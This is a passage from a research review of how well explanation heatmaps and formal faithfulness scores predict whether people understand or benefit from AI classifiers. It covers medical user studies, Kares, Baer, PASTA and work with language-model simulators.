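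Few clinical researchers have tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues found that only 11 of the 51 studies considered this, and only six tested it explicitly. Two found a benefit, and both used a format designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives, such as evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one of the others, by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when the AI added maps of the tumour's location than when it gave the simplest form of advice.

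The reviewers conclude that explanations based on examples look more promising than heatmaps, which fits the results with similar images on ImageNet. But the evidence is still thin. The strongest study they cite compared altered versions of medical images with heatmaps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. Its 118 participants preferred the altered images, but they weren't medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than correct diagnoses.

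Results from hospitals are also mixed. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work on chest X-rays, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Because they received the predictions and heatmaps together, the study can't show the effect of either alone. Liu and colleagues, who also used Grad-CAM, reported that doctors at three centres became significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries.

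Mehrizi and colleagues ran the largest experiment on wrong advice that the reviewers found, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Some saw heatmaps and others saw heatmaps with numerical descriptions, but neither made them less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand instead of computing them from a model, so errors in a heatmap method can't explain the result.

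## Whether model-based scores predict benefit to people

Some researchers hope that model-based scores can replace tests with people, but early studies found little evidence that they can. Colin and colleagues saw no clear link between deletion scores and how well people learned to predict a classifier, and Nguyen and colleagues found that overlap scores were at best weakly related to people's accuracy in judging labels. Two later experiments examined this question directly. Kares and colleagues evaluated three existing heatmap methods using people's opinions, people's abilities and seven formal measures. Baer, Zhang and colleagues, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, made heatmaps that were wrong by known amounts and measured what people learned from them.

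### Three methods and three kinds of test

Kares and colleagues gave each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology heatmaps from one method, either Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three photographs from one ImageNet class with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that class a ResNet-50 labels correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs the model would label correctly. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that guided backpropagation would do best, on the theory that human perception favours edges over surfaces.

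| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The Grad-CAM group gave significantly closer estimates than both other groups. It also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group, but not significantly fewer than the guided backpropagation group.

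These results don't show that Grad-CAM helped anyone, because no group worked without heatmaps. ResNet-50 labels roughly three-quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time, less often than any group. How the heatmaps were displayed may also explain some of Grad-CAM's lead of two to three points. Its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's over none. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to limit the problem by showing the original photograph above every heatmap.

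### A score read in the wrong direction

The formal measures covered four properties. Insertion, deletion and monotonicity measured faithfulness; monotonicity is the correlation between the heatmap's values and the class score as pixels are added back to the image. Entropy and sparseness measured how concentrated the heatmap was. Average sensitivity measured how much the heatmap changed when the image changed slightly, and the energy-based pointing game measured the heatmap's overlap with a box around the object.

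| Measure | Better according to the paper | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Sparseness | Lower | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy-based pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

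Guided backpropagation scored best on five of the seven measures and Grad-CAM on one, once sparseness is read in the right direction. Kares and colleagues took a low value as the sign of a concise heatmap, which gives counts of four and two instead. But they computed sparseness with Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, and its documentation marks higher values as better. Quantus defines sparseness as the Gini index of the heatmap's absolute scores, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the total. The entropy results support the correction. Entropy falls as a heatmap becomes more concentrated, and guided backpropagation has the lowest entropy, followed by LIME and then Grad-CAM. Sparseness gives the same order when higher is better.

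The correction matters more for another analysis in the paper, which examined whether people made smaller errors on classes whose heatmaps had better scores. The researchers averaged each measure over the three heatmaps for a class and related it to the error in people's estimates, separately for each method. These are the 12 significant results, with sparseness corrected:

| Measure | Better score, smaller error | Better score, larger error |
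|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided backpropagation, LIME | |
| Energy-based pointing game | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | |
| Sparseness | Guided backpropagation, LIME | |
| Entropy | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Insertion | | LIME |
| Monotonicity | | Guided backpropagation |
| Average sensitivity | | Grad-CAM, LIME |

With the published direction, five results went the expected way and seven went the opposite way. After the correction, seven go the expected way and five go the opposite way. Kares and colleagues warned that developers might have to choose between concise heatmaps and heatmaps that people understand. Most of the support for that warning came from the reversed measure, and only Grad-CAM's entropy result still supports it.

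The researchers singled out deletion and the pointing game as the most promising measures, and sparseness can now be added, but none of the three is ready to replace a user study. Each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, so a single unusual class could have produced several of the significant results. A class that is easy for the network to classify might also have tidy heatmaps and an accuracy that people guess well. The score would then track people's errors even if the heatmaps helped no one. The effect could also be small in practice. For guided backpropagation, a drop in the deletion score from 0.07 to 0.05 was associated with an improvement of less than one percentage point.

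### Different tasks, different winners

Guided backpropagation won on the formal measures and Grad-CAM won with people, but this alone is weak evidence that formal scores fail to predict benefit to people. With three methods, two unrelated rankings share a winner one time in three, and two moderately related rankings can easily have different winners. Guided backpropagation's formal scores are also suspect, because its edge-like heatmaps hardly change when researchers scramble the network's weights. Kares and colleagues suggest that the method may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, but they call the evidence inconclusive, and an auditor would need better evidence than these scores.

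Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, asked 62 people whether partly covered faces were happy or angry. The researchers uncovered between 5% and 60% of each face's pixels, in the order given by plain gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or guided backpropagation. People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by relevance propagation and then gradients. When an emotion classifier was given the same partly covered faces, the ranking of the methods was not stable, and at some stages the classifier did best with gradients.

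In effect, this was an insertion test with people in place of the network. It measured how well people recognise a face from fragments, which edges help them do, but not whether they learned how the classifier works. The experiment also used only ten faces and one network, so the classifier's ranking may have been unstable because there was too little data.

### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

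People can recognise a dog without a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues chose an unfamiliar task. They generated curves, each a random walk of 200 points with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The added peak or valley covered 30 points at a random position, and a simulated classifier used it to label every curve. The random walk also had peaks and valleys, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look. They still had to examine the curve there, because the position of the highlight didn't reveal the class.

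At 100% correctness, the whole highlighted region lay on the added peak or valley. For the other levels, the researchers shifted the region sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay there, keeping the colours and smoothness the same. They randomly assigned 200 people to the four levels. With the heatmap always in view, each person predicted the classifier's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without. Afterwards, the participants described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

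| Heatmap correctness | Average accuracy without feedback | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower at 55% correctness (9.0 to 24.0). The 8.1-point drop from 85% to 70% correctness was also significant. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

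When heatmap correctness dropped from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and a statistical test ruled out a fall of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues infer a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors do no more harm. A simpler explanation is that accuracy was already close to chance. At 70% correctness, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so a further fall of ten points would have put them well below chance. The plateau is therefore poor evidence that people tolerate bad heatmaps. If anything, the results suggest that this task allowed little error, since a highlight covering 21 of the 30 relevant points barely helped.

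With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody exceeded 75%. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 described the classifier's rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern, so some people apparently learned to use the heatmap without being able to state the rule. Some participants also thought they understood the AI when they didn't. At the two lowest levels of correctness, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% at the highest.

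### What each design can prove

Baer and colleagues randomly assigned people to levels of correctness and changed only the position of the highlight, so they can claim that correctness caused the difference in accuracy. Kares and colleagues randomly assigned people to methods. They can conclude that Grad-CAM, as displayed, led to better estimates than LIME, but they can't attribute the difference to a deletion or insertion score, because the methods also differed in resolution, shape and background. Within each method, the links between scores and errors are only correlations across classes.

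The causal claim covers only a narrow kind of correctness, though. Baer and colleagues defined correctness as overlap with a region they had planted, and they didn't test whether a deletion score would have detected the shifts. Their simulated classifier was also always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the classifier was also correct about the task. The experiment therefore didn't cover cases like the husky classifier, where an accurate heatmap marks evidence that is wrong for the task. Because every group had heatmaps, it is also unclear whether the worst ones misled people or merely failed to help.

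### Why scores and benefit come apart

The experiment with shifted highlights suggests that a heatmap's true correctness makes a difference to people, at least when the errors are large and the task makes people depend on the heatmap. A lack of any such effect is therefore a less likely reason for the weak correlations, but several other explanations remain.

Most studies compare so few methods that one unusual method could hide or create a correlation between model-based scores and benefit to people. Colin and colleagues compared six methods, while Kares and colleagues compared three, as did Biessmann and Refiano. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by varying the correctness of the explanations directly.

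The methods may also be too similar in correctness for a user study to detect any effect. With 51 people in each group, Baer and colleagues could not establish a difference between 85% and 100% correctness. Even across their full range, from 55% to 100%, correctness accounted for only about 13% of the variation in participants' accuracy, based on the published averages and standard deviations. Colin and colleagues had 30 people per group, which would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way if their participants varied as much. In the study by Kares and colleagues, the three methods' pointing-game scores ranged only from 0.39 to 0.44. But a narrow range doesn't explain their deletion result, because guided backpropagation's score was little more than half of Grad-CAM's (lower is better), yet its users' estimates were worse.

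Differences in appearance could also hide a real effect of faithfulness. A faithful heatmap that looks like scattered dots may help people less than a slightly wrong one with a clear shape. Only the experiment with shifted highlights kept appearance constant.

In other studies, people may have needed the heatmap too little for its quality to matter. Nguyen and colleagues' users could often check a label by recognising the object, and participants estimating ResNet-50's accuracy could consider how hard the photographs looked. Baer and colleagues used unfamiliar curves, so their participants could not rely on such cues.

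Neither experiment isolates the last explanation, that the scores are poor measures of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues planted a known answer instead of using the scores, while Kares and colleagues used the scores but had no known answer to check them against. But in the second study, guided backpropagation had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Two measures of faithfulness that rank the same heatmaps so differently can't both be good predictors of what people will learn.

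### Combining the measures

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether several weak measures work better together, using counterfactual explanations instead of heatmaps. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the model's output, such as how a poisonous mushroom's features would have to differ for a model to classify it as edible. In the study, 167 people rated 85 such explanations for predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

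Only one of seven standard measures correlated significantly with overall ratings across the three datasets, at 0.307. It compares how close the changed case lies to training examples of its new class and of other classes. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. The meaning of the significant correlation is uncertain because the rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, better scores went with worse ratings.

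Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 combinations of the measures. Linear models did worse on average than predicting the mean rating. In the heart disease data, the best non-linear model used three measures and explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction, and adding more measures made the predictions worse. The study could reliably detect only large correlations within each dataset, and it measured opinions rather than usefulness. It still shows that the problem isn't limited to heatmaps.

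### Scores trained on people's ratings

Researchers can train a score to predict people's judgements, rather than rely on a formal measure to match them. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, did this with a system called PASTA. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods, 14 of which produce heatmaps. The annotators judged, among other things, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the class name and the photograph with the heatmap laid over it.

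For the questions about trust and agreement with one's own explanation, PASTA's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the annotators' most common answers, compared with 0.84 for a randomly chosen annotator. For ease of understanding, the correlation was only about 0.25.

PASTA predicts people's preferences, but there is no evidence yet that it predicts usefulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe human evaluation as good at assessing usefulness, but their annotators never used a heatmap to predict an output or make a decision. The scoring network receives no information about the classifier beyond the class name, so it would give the same score to an identical heatmap drawn by hand. When the researchers altered RISE to maximise the PASTA score alone, RISE's heatmaps marked invented areas of interest and left out others.

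The ratings were almost uncorrelated with measured faithfulness. The researchers computed faithfulness with four kinds of replacement value, including the filling from neighbouring pixels used in ROAD, and its correlations with ratings on the four questions about heatmap quality lay between −0.05 and 0.11. The study covered 14 heatmap methods and thousands of heatmaps, so a lack of methods is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. The researchers also used PASTA to choose the best-rated heatmap for each image, which left average faithfulness about the same, at 0.063 compared with 0.058. They conclude that this confirms heatmaps can please people more without becoming less faithful, but both values are near zero, so there was little faithfulness to lose.

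People may even prefer heatmaps that help them less. PASTA's annotators gave better ratings to heatmaps that stayed stable when the image changed slightly, with a rank correlation of up to 0.33. In the study by Kares and colleagues, participants tended to estimate the classifier's accuracy better when heatmaps from Grad-CAM and LIME were less stable. PASTA's annotators also slightly preferred less concentrated heatmaps, whereas Kares and colleagues' participants tended to make better estimates with more concentrated ones from guided backpropagation and LIME. The two studies used different people, images and tasks, so this is only a hint, but a developer who optimised heatmaps for ratings could make them less useful.

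Preferences also don't carry over well between studies. The students who rated heatmaps for Bhusal and colleagues favoured those from adversarially trained classifiers, which were more concentrated rather than less. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a paper on rejecting low-quality explanations, criticises PASTA for judging quality only from the human side and aims to combine it with measures of the model. Such a combination could catch a heatmap that is attractive but unfaithful, but it would still need data on how people perform with each heatmap to predict usefulness.

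### Language models in place of participants

Performance data is cheaper to collect when a language model, rather than a person, makes the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this form of forward simulation with text classifiers and several kinds of explanation, including LIME scores for words. The language models saw explained examples and then predicted a classifier's output for new texts.

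Explanations made little difference because the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves. On several datasets, they matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs when given only a description of the task and the class names. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so the language models must have made many of the same mistakes even without explanations.

When the class names were hidden behind labels such as "Class_1", an explanation that only revealed the name behind each label scored higher than every other concept-based explanation in the test, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, along with more examples of the classifier's errors. For heatmaps, researchers would also have to check that the same ones help both people and a simulator that takes images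 as input.
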